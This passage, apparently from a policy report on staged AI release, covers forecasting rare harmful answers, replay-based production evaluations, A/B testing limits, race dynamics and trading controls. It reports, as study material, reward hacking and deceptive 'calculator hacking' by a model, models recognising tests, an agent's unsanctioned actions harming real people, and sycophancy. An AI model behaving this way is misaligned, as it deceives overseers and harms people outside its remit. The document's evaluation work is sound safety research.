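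Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 10⁻⁸ probability of getting a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Under a power law, the exponent will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, so the worst of 10,000 should reach 10⁻² and the worst of 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. A company that asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no dangerous answers, but among 100,000 questions it should expect one that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten.

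Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, with artificial questions about making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was about 50-fold (1.7 powers of ten), so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are the worse kind of error because they give the company false comfort. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

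The main experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that assessed whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst question would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

These forecasts cover at most 1,000 times as many questions as the test. Going from 90,000 questions to 100 million is another factor of about 1,000, and Jones and colleagues lacked the resources to check their extrapolation at that scale. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users change or attackers adapt. Someone must also specify a behaviour before it can be forecast.

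Replaying real conversations partly avoids that last problem. OpenAI published an early version of the method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. According to a passage from that publication, quoted by a forum user called Jayjader, calculator hacking came from a training bug that rewarded superficial web use, and it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. Replay could expose the habit without a specially written test because it appeared in ordinary conversations.

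The 2026 follow-up by Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million conversations and compared replay with a conventional set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for seven, about what chance would give. The sample is small, and replay's forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was still far too low. But for a company deciding whether to release a model, knowing which problems are getting worse is more useful than having precise figures for the others.

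Replay also largely avoids making models suspect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every conventional test set they tried, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classed only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests apparently came from users who were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

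Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send messages. Letting an unreleased model do so on live systems risks the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, a model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

OpenAI has used a second model to simulate the files and websites an agent works with. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given an agent. At first, a model asked to tell the simulated runs from the real ones mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

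Outsiders such as regulators and universities can do a rougher version themselves to check a company's figures. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat estimates were better than might be expected from conversations two years old.

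Replaying past conversations is still likely to miss very rare disasters. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail this way about ten times a day. They suggest sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. This should help with dangers that old conversations can trigger, but it will not help much with abilities that only the new model has, because users were not yet asking for them.

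OpenAI still uses the method, which its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists alongside fixed tests, monitoring of the company's internal use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the failures into tests. It found that improving the model's performance on those tests made its behaviour safer once it was back in use. This supports learning from use, but the evidence comes from a few thousand employees at most rather than from the public.

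### What ordinary software teams have learned from experiments

Large websites have run far more live experiments than AI companies have released models. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi et al., 2009) reports that only about a third of the changes tested there improved the metric they were meant to improve. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) adds that another third had no clear effect and a third made things worse. At Bing and Google, where engineers had already made most of the obvious improvements, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

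Somebody thought each of those changes was worth building. If engineers are this bad at predicting whether a new button will help, they should be modest about predicting what a new model will do. This is the best evidence that practitioners need to learn from use. It is weaker evidence for releasing things to everyone, because the engineers learned by giving some users the change and others the old version. It also concerns whether changes were useful, which is easier to measure than whether they were safe.

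An experiment with too few users can miss a real harm. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16σ²/δ² users for an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ, where σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. If one user in 1,000 normally complains, σ² is about 0.001. A company then needs 16 × 0.001 / 0.001², or 16,000, users in each group to detect a doubling of complaints, and 1.6 million to detect a 10% rise. Releasing a new version to the first 1% of users will quickly reveal that it crashes, but may not reveal that it gives slightly worse medical advice.

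A metric can also improve when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show some users very poor search results. Searches per person in that group rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search repeatedly and the advertisements looked good next to the results. Engineers who had gone by those two figures alone would have shipped the bug. GPT-4o's live tests misled OpenAI in much the same way, except that users liked the flattering responses.

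Gradual release alone is a weaker tool than an experiment. If a team gives a new version to 5% of users on Tuesday and sees more crashes on Wednesday, it does not know whether the new version caused them, because something else may also have changed. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a study of practice at Microsoft, recommends combining the two. At each stage, the team randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one and compares the groups before moving on. The people in the early stages are often employees or enthusiasts, so a good result among them may not hold for everyone else. The study explains how to run such releases but does not measure how many failures they prevent, because it has no comparison group of software released without these precautions.

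Surveys give a rough idea of how release frequency relates to stability. DORA, a Google research programme, asks thousands of software professionals each year how often their teams release changes and how many of those changes need urgent repair. In its 2024 report, the best-performing teams released several times a day and reported that about 5% of their changes failed, while the worst released at most once a month and reported that 40% failed. This difference supports frequent small releases, but the results for the groups in between weaken the case. Teams releasing between once a day and once a week reported a failure rate of 20%, twice that of teams releasing between once a week and once a month.

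Cause and effect are also unclear. Frequent releases may make a team safer because each change is small and easy to undo, or a team with excellent tests may feel able to release often. The findings on AI coding tools suggest that speed doesn't help without small changes and good tests. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability, and suggested that AI was encouraging people to make bigger changes. By 2025, AI use was associated with faster delivery, but still with worse stability.

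A web team that ships 20 lines of code can usually tell which ones broke the page. An AI company that cites such teams as a model for its own releases is making much larger changes. A new frontier model replaces everything at once, so it is harder to trace a fault to a particular change.

### Harms that never reach the dashboard

A dashboard shows what users do in the days after a release, so it misses harms that develop slowly. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may be happy with it in October and fail an exam in June. By then, the company has closed the experiment and probably replaced the model, and nothing in its logs connects the exam to the chatbot.

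Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to report. If slightly wrong advice makes ten million people each one percentage point more likely to skip a vaccination, about 100,000 more people will skip it. None of them can know that the advice made the difference. To find the effect, the company would have to follow a large random group of users on each version and ask about vaccinations, which it would do only if it already suspected a problem.

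Harm to people who are not users is even harder to detect, because an A/B test compares two groups of users. Suppose the new version is better at writing scam emails. The scammers will be satisfied with it, and their victims may be in either group or neither. If the victims are spread evenly across the two groups, both are harmed equally and the harm creates no difference between them. A survey of Grok users' satisfaction would also have missed the people Grok insulted in July 2025.

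Some effects do not appear until most people use the system. If 1% of job applicants use a chatbot to write their letters, they may get more interviews, and a trial would then show a benefit. If everyone uses it, employers may stop reading letters, which would leave applicants who write good letters themselves worse off than before. Similarly, trading programs can set off one another's selling when many are in use, which a small trial would not show.

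Companies can look for slow harms by keeping a small random group on the old version for six months and comparing it with everyone else, though that group gets an inferior product if the new version turns out to be better. To find harms to outsiders, they have to look beyond their own data, for instance at fraud reports, exam results or complaints from people who never signed up. This evidence arrives late, is noisy, and seldom shows which company's model was involved.

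## Whether the reasons hold as arguments

The harm a release has done is hard to add up when it is slow and scattered, so practitioners and their critics often argue from general reasons instead. None of the nine reasons is a complete argument as practitioners usually give it. Similarly, a surgeon who rightly says that only real patients can show how well a new operation works still has to explain why this patient should go first.

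### Learning from use and limited damage

Learning from use and limited damage need each other. Together they make a good argument for a small release:

1. Some of the system's faults will appear only in real use.
2. A small release will reveal them.
3. A small release can do only a little harm before the company stops it.
4. What the company learns is worth more than that harm.
5. Therefore, the company should start with a small release.

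Suppose releasing a system to everyone brings a benefit of 10, and there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If the flaw would cause 50 in harm, full release is worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 on average. If it would cause 5,000 in harm, full release is worth 10 − 0.05 × 5,000 = −240 on average, and the company should keep the system to itself.

Now suppose the company starts with 1% of users, and any flaw shows up at that stage. The first stage brings a benefit of 0.1, and the company then has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong and collecting the other 9.9. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the first stage can do at most 0.5 or 50 of harm, instead of 50 or 5,000.

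| Plan | Flaw would do 50 of harm | Flaw would do 5,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Full release at once | 7.5 | −240 |
| 1% first, harm grows with exposure | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 1% first, harm is the same at any exposure | 7.0 | −240.5 |

Starting with a small release limits the harm from a dangerous system only if that harm grows with the number of users. The harm from crashes, wrong answers and flattery does, since half as many users means roughly half as many victims. But if a model can explain how to make a new virus, one user may be enough to cause serious harm. If 1,000 of its users would like to make such a virus, a random 1% of all users will include about ten of them.

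The plan also depends on the first stage finding the flaw, because otherwise the company gives the flawed system to everyone. If the flaw would do 5,000 of harm, a first stage that misses it more than about 3% of the time makes the plan worse than never releasing. By the rule of three, a small trial cannot detect a rare flaw that reliably.

A practitioner can reply that the first users need not be a random 1%. Anthropic, for example, chose partners for Mythos Preview who were unlikely to attack anybody. Choosing users this way greatly strengthens the third premise but weakens the second, because vetted partners do not behave like the public and will not show the company how criminals would use the model.

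Practitioners also tend to overstate the first premise. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a technology people have little experience with amounts to an experiment on society. The first of his 16 conditions for doing this acceptably is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. OpenAI's flattering update failed this condition, because the company could have written a test for flattery.

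### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why an irreversible choice needs a stronger case than a reversible one. A government that leaves a wild valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but if it floods the valley now, it can't restore it after learning how valuable the wildlife was. A government that expects to know more next year should therefore count the loss of the option to decide later against building now, even if it doesn't mind taking risks.

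The same reasoning applies to the milder flaw in the example. Suppose full release is irreversible, a year's delay would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9, and research during that year would reveal any flaw. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, while releasing now is worth 7.5. A manager who asked only whether the release would do more good than harm would wrongly release now. Waiting is no longer better if the delay reduces the benefits by more than about 2.1.

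The cloud engineer could object that the team won't learn anything by waiting. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of knowledge that people gain whether or not anyone builds the reservoir. If the flaw shows up only in live use, a year's delay loses 1 and gains nothing. So people may agree about the size of the danger and disagree about waiting only because they expect the information to come from different places. Where it comes from varies from case to case. OpenAI learned a good deal about GPT-2 in nine months without publishing the full model, but it could not have learned in a laboratory how many people would ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

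David Collingridge described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote of new technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people know what a technology does, it has become part of ordinary life and is slow and expensive to change.

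Practitioners can use this to argue for releasing early, while the system is still easy to alter, and critics can use it to argue that the release is what makes the system hard to alter. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it. A company can restore last month's model in five minutes, but this leaves in place whatever people did because of the software. A publisher that has dismissed its translators, for example, cannot get them back that quickly.

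Van de Poel explains that Collingridge himself favoured trial and error and blamed several costly technical failures on the lack of it. He wanted decisions made in small steps and technologies flexible enough to correct. This supports gradual release by a company that keeps its customers able to leave, but not by one that talks about learning while doing all it can to make its model indispensable.

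### Published weights

Meta could not take back Llama 4's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run the model, once people had downloaded them. A company that publishes weights also cannot limit the release to 1% of users first, because the first person to download them can pass them on to everyone else. Van de Poel's third condition is that whoever runs an experiment can adapt or stop it, and a company that publishes weights gives up that control.

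Nobody can recall published weights, but this doesn't show that publishing them is wrong, since nobody can recall a chemistry textbook either. Published weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and let a small clinic run one without sending patients' records to a large company. Irreversibility also benefits the clinic, because no supplier can withdraw the model or double its price.

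Some of the harm can also be partly reversed. If a model gives wrong drug doses, its maker can publish a corrected version, and most clinics will install it. But people who want to use a model for fraud will keep the version that suits them. The harm that remains after a correction is therefore mostly deliberate misuse, which is the kind of harm that depends least on the number of users.

A developer can keep its options open by offering the model as a service for six months before publishing the weights. During that time, it can learn from ordinary use, and its staff can try to remove the model's safeguards by retraining it, as strangers will do later. Neither step shows what people could do with the same weights and better tools in three years. For a model that might do 5,000 of harm, the developer needs a good reason to think that no such surprise is coming, or that an equally capable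 model is already public.

### How small and how slow the steps must be

The argument for gradual adaptation also holds only if each step is small, people have time to adjust before the next, and what they learn from one step helps with the next.

An improvement that looks small on a test can have large effects. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps, and one mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 1% of attacks. If the next release raises that accuracy to 90% and the one after raises it to 98%, the share of attacks completed rises to 12% and then to 67%.

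A small improvement in ability can also reach a huge number of people. Van de Poel traces the case for small steps partly to the philosopher Karl Popper, who favoured experiments in a limited part of society over revolutionary change. A slightly better chatbot that reaches 500 million people in a week is not that kind of experiment, because if it does something unexpected, there is no unaffected community nearby to compare with or copy.

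The speed of releases matters too. A school that needs a year to adjust to each model, but gets a new one every three months, falls further behind with each release. Making each step half as big but releasing twice as often leaves the school with the same amount of work.

OpenAI could fairly reply that one large release after two years would come without warning and leave the school further behind that day. Small releases do limit the biggest single shock, and they show people what kind of thing is coming. This is a reason to prefer several small releases to one large one over the same period, but it doesn't show that two years is long enough to adapt. A company that relies on gradual adaptation should be able to say what evidence would persuade it that people were falling behind, and what it would then do.

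### Saving more lives than waiting would

The best worked-out case for net benefit concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing their sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They estimated road deaths under hundreds of possible futures. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term, according to findings quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

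The argument is that self-driving cars are already a little safer than human drivers, that every year of delay leaves more dangerous drivers on the road, and that we should choose the policy under which fewer people die. But different people may die under that policy. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes a figure of 35,200 deaths on American roads in 2015. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and were 10% safer, 3,520 fewer people would die each year. But the cars might do this by preventing 7,000 deaths from drunk and tired driving while causing 3,480 new ones, perhaps because they are bad at recognising people who push bicycles across the road at night. Those 3,480 people would have lived if the cars had not been deployed, and many would never have ridden in one.

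Kalra and Groves can reply that the 7,000 didn't agree to share the road with drunk drivers either, and that refusing to release the cars is also a choice about who dies. This reply is convincing if nobody knows beforehand who will be in which group, because everyone then has a reason to accept cars that lower their own risk. It is much less convincing if cyclists can see that their risk is going up so that motorists' risk can come down. The company would then owe cyclists more than a reduction in total deaths. It could, for example, keep the cars off certain roads at night until the cars improve.

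It would also be hard to confirm that the cars are 10% safer. That improvement would mean about 0.98 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09, and a fleet would have to drive roughly 22 billion miles before the difference would normally be statistically significant at 95% confidence. Crashes and injuries would provide evidence sooner, but a regulator who follows Kalra and Groves will in practice be relying on a judgement that the cars are probably safer.

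Makers of frontier models can borrow only part of this argument. A car crash kills a few people at most, and the number of crashes grows with use, so early mistakes cannot cancel the lives saved over 30 years. Cars can also be compared with human drivers, but a chatbot that helps with tax returns, loneliness and computer code has no such baseline, and a small chance that it causes enormous harm could outweigh everything else. With a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 5,000, a company should release the model if it estimates the chance of that harm at 0.1% but not at 0.3%, and few companies could defend an estimate that precise.

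Appeals to good results so far and to deadlines are incomplete versions of the same argument. A trading firm's profits can show that a model is worth running, but only if the future resembles the past and the record is long enough to include the worst days. Missing a deadline will hurt the company, perhaps by losing it a client. That harm should be counted, but it is seldom large compared with a serious harm to outsiders, and a promise to a client does not entitle the company to harm somebody else.

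### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considered a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but knows that another candidate will take the job if he refuses. The corresponding argument for a release is:

1. A rival will soon release a similar system, whatever this company does.
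2. This company's release will therefore do no additional harm.
3. It isn't wrong to do something that does no additional harm.
4. Therefore, the release isn't wrong.

Glover noticed that the same argument would excuse a hired killer, since someone is always willing to take the work. Many people would reject the third premise for that reason. They might follow Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may see a lie triumph but will not take part in it. Glover was wary of this view because, if refusing does make things worse, the person who refuses avoids taking part in a wrong while other people suffer as a result.

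Glover preferred to attack the second premise. A scientist who refuses the job can do something useful instead, which the candidate who replaces him might not have done. Refusing on principle may also make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and secretly work slowly, but Glover warned that so much pretence may spread to the rest of his life. These effects won't always be enough to justify refusing, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do less harm by accepting.

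AI companies are usually well known, so when a leading developer releases a model, rivals can point to the release as proof that such models are acceptable, and customers come to expect one from every company. Glover called these self-reinforcing effects spirals. They can also run in the other direction, since one company's refusal makes it a little easier for the next to refuse.

Small contributions to a harm count as well. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Troubled by conscience, they return a week later and each take a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch. Similarly, if 100 companies each release a tool that adds a little to the supply of fake product reviews, each is responsible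 for its share even if no shopper could notice the difference one tool makes.

Glover treated harms with a sharp threshold differently. Once a candidate has enough votes to win an election, another vote changes nothing. Likewise, if a working recipe for a poison is already easy to find, a second chatbot that repeats it may add nothing. The competition reason is therefore most plausible when the damage is already done, and a company about to be first cannot use it.

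Politicians have defended arms sales to oppressive governments by saying that somebody else would sell the weapons. Christensen (2020) replies in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that such sales often do leave the victims worse off. Even judged only by its consequences, refusing to sell can help, because the buyer may have to pay more, wait longer or accept something worse. In AI, five months passed before a rival matched Mythos Preview, long enough for defenders to repair some of their software.

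### A race that each team is right to run

The first premise can be true for every company because every other company believes it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

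Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

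se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The table uses μ = 1, which means the largest possible gap in ability is worth as much in the race as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows anyone's ability | Risk if everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
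| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. They were surprised that knowledge of rivals' progress does too. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, while one that doesn't know where its rivals are has to consider that it might already be far ahead.

When two teams have an enmity of 1, know nothing about either team's ability and both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time and its expected value rises to 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54, while its rival's falls to 0.32. The rival is therefore right that it would lose out by being careful alone. But if both keep cutting safety until neither gains by cutting further, each ends up with a safety level of 0.5 and an expected value of 0.25,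 half what it would have if both stayed careful.

An agreement to keep safety at 1 would double what each team can expect. Each team could still gain by cheating, but only about 0.04, so a modest penalty would be enough if inspectors could detect the cheating. Without inspection, the agreement would depend on trust. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Inspectors would have to be careful about what they published, because in this model a report that the teams are equally capable could make the race more dangerous. The model doesn't cover reports about how safe each team is.

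Real companies differ from these teams in important ways. The model has a single race with one prize, but several AI companies sell similar products and release new ones every few months, so a company that comes second can still do well. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, but they may also attract customers, such as a bank that prefers an agent that doesn't exceed its instructions. The model also understates the danger in one respect, because it assumes only the winner can cause a disaster, when a careless company in fourth place can cause one too.

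The teams also all have the same preferences, so the model cannot show whether Anthropic is right that a careful developer should join the race. It does show that when μ and e are both 1 and the teams have no knowledge of ability, adding a third team like the first two raises the risk from 50% to 67%. To make the race safer, a newcomer has to be careful enough, or influential enough, to offset that increase.

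### People who never agreed

Someone who rides a motorcycle after reading the accident figures has accepted a risk, and the manufacturer hasn't wronged them by selling the motorcycle. The disclosed-risk argument applies the same reasoning to people who use an AI system after a warning.

A warning works best for a known risk to the person who reads it. A user who reads "This chatbot may give wrong answers" learns to check the dose on the packet, but not that the chatbot may encourage their eating disorder. OpenAI could hardly have warned of that before April 2025, because it had not tested for it. Van de Poel points out that the information a reasonable person would need is sometimes not available for a new technology. So if a company sincerely admits that it cannot predict its system, that limits what its users can have agreed to.

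Many of the people at risk are not users. The people Grok insulted had not agreed to anything, and neither has a pensioner who receives a convincing scam email. Requiring consent from everyone affected would make even roads impossible to build. Van de Poel objects that nobody could identify all the people a technology might affect, and that each of them would have a veto however large the benefit to everyone else.

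He therefore replaces individual consent with several protections. People should know that the experiment is happening, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. To stop a majority from sacrificing a few people, the organisers should also protect the vulnerable, share the risks and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

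An AI company can meet some of these conditions by itself, such as explaining plainly what it doesn't know, giving teenagers extra protection and setting money aside for compensation. Customers can withdraw by closing their accounts, but job applicants can't opt out when an employer uses a model to read their applications. A company also can't grant itself democratic approval, even if it has many subscribers.

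Van de Poel says his conditions are not a checklist and that other moral reasons can outweigh them. This flexibility is sensible, since a new model might help doctors in an epidemic before any parliament could meet. But it leaves open who decides whether those reasons are strong enough. If the company decides, the people who never agreed still have no say.

### Errors that everyone expected

People who say that failure is unavoidable usually argue that every complex system fails, that nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid, and that the prospect of failure is therefore no reason to hold a system back. But even if some failures are unavoidable, a particular failure may have been avoidable. Anyone who drives for 40 years will probably have an accident, but that doesn't excuse a driver who crashes while reading a text message.

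The maker could also have avoided the failure by not releasing the system. Practitioners will answer that by this standard nobody could release anything, including hospital software that saves lives. They are right, so we should not demand perfection. But to show that a particular release is worthwhile despite its failures, they have to go back to comparing its benefits with its harms.

Helen Nissenbaum's essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) lists bugs among four barriers to holding anyone responsible for harm done by computers. She did not deny that large programs contain errors of modelling, design and coding, but she objected to accepting them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, part of her reasoning is that without clear standards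 for negligence, people cannot tell an innocent bug from a careless one, so they tend to excuse both.

Machine learning makes the excuse more convincing. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, concede that some errors are part of how these systems work. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its maker can say that any single mistake was expected. If accuracy falls after release, the maker can blame a bug instead of admitting that it tested the model on the wrong patients.

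The maker can use these excuses only if nobody counts the mistakes. A 94% accurate model should make about 600 mistakes across 10,000 patients, give or take 50. If it makes 900, chance does not explain the extra 300, and somebody should find the cause. Cooper and colleagues also note that an error that was once inevitable can become negligent when new tools appear. Engineers who missed the Claude Code bug in March 2026 had a fair excuse, but it would be weaker now that a newer model can find such bugs.

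Nissenbaum recommended assuming that someone is answerable for a failure until a careful inquiry shows that it was nobody's fault. She also wanted to keep the question of who is answerable separate from the question of who pays. The maker of the cancer model may have done nothing wrong in any of the 600 patients' cases, but it knew before release that there would be about 600, and it could have arranged second opinions for them.

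## What release rules in trading and AI require

Regulators in the United States and Europe require trading firms to assume that their programs will sometimes go wrong and to limit the damage in advance, whereas nobody forces the maker of the cancer model to arrange second opinions. AI developers face newer rules, which mostly require them to document how they manage risks and to report serious incidents.

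### Limits that act before the order

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It covers brokers that send orders to a US exchange, for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a program that malfunctions and keeps sending orders for 300 shares at $20 a share. At 1,000 orders a second, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. The SEC therefore wanted software to check each order before it reached the exchange. With a $10 million limit, the software would start rejecting orders after about 1,667 of them, less than two seconds into the malfunction, even if the broker did not know the cause.

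The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would take them or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange and trusted them to be careful. Each year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, that certification should be based on periodic tests of the controls.

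Brokers had to comply from July 2011, but when Knight Capital's router failed a year later, it kept sending orders after the account exceeded its limit.

### Named approvers and kill switches

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), requires a firm to test a program away from its live systems. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise its release and any substantial update. The firm must record who made each material change, who approved it and when. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for it and cannot pass responsibility to the supplier as some of the AI engineers did.

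Before releasing a program, the firm must cap the number of products the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. The Commission wants cautious limits even for a program that has already done well on another exchange.

While the program is running, the trader in charge and a member of a risk team who does not report to that trader must both watch it. Alerts must reach them within five seconds. The firm needs a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and compliance staff must always be able to reach the people who can use it. The firm must also have a strategy switch off automatically after it repeats a set number of times, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's repeated orders while its technicians were still looking for the fault.

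Every year the firm must assess its own compliance and test that its systems can handle twice the peak message traffic of the previous six months. Doubling is a rough margin, and a market crash could bring more traffic than that.

RTS 6 lets a firm match the depth of its review to the size of the change. This provision looks weak in light of the postmortems, because CrowdStrike and OpenAI both released changes that had seemed minor to them. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, partly addresses this by warning that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. It also suggests that firms consider new tests when they retrain a machine-learning model.

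ESMA also wants firms to apply limits to both a whole order and the smaller orders they split it into. Otherwise a program stuck in a loop could send thousands of small orders that each look normal. Traders should not be able to override these limits themselves. ESMA (2026) noted when publishing the briefing that it is not binding, but national regulators use it to judge firms.

### How much a firm has to understand

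The Market Access Rule does not require a broker to understand why a program buys or sells. RTS 6 requires enough staff with technical knowledge of the firm's systems and strategies, but compliance staff need only "a general understanding" of how the programs work. A firm like Tyler Capital can therefore trade with a model whose individual decisions nobody can explain, as long as staff know how the firm built and tested it and what limits apply to it.

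ESMA may want more than this. In its briefing, it acknowledges that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, but concludes that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. If that means explaining every trade, it would rule out deep neural networks. But ESMA bases this on the rule about general understanding, so it more likely wants an overall account of what the model does. The law firm Linklaters also reads it as a duty to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions, but that reading doesn't settle how detailed the explanation has to be.

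RTS 6 also requires firms to use testing methods that ensure a program "does not behave in an unintended manner". Nobody can ensure that by testing a neural network, and Parnas would have doubted that anyone could for any large program. Because firms cannot fully meet this requirement, the limits matter more.

### What the British regulator found

Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade their own money. The regulator read their latest self-assessments and supporting documents, requested data and met with the firms. All ten had adequate limits on orders. Firms released programs slowly and in stages, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

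The FCA found more problems with testing and paperwork. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms had outdated policies or left whole parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. The FCA required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten firms (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

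Ten firms are a small sample, and much of the evidence came from the firms themselves. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a firm can see a limit in its software work every day, while a written policy can be out of date for years before anybody needs it. However, when ESMA did its own check in 2024, following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, it found that most firms had limits but set them up in different and not always robust ways.

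### The EU's duties for AI developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. Most have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

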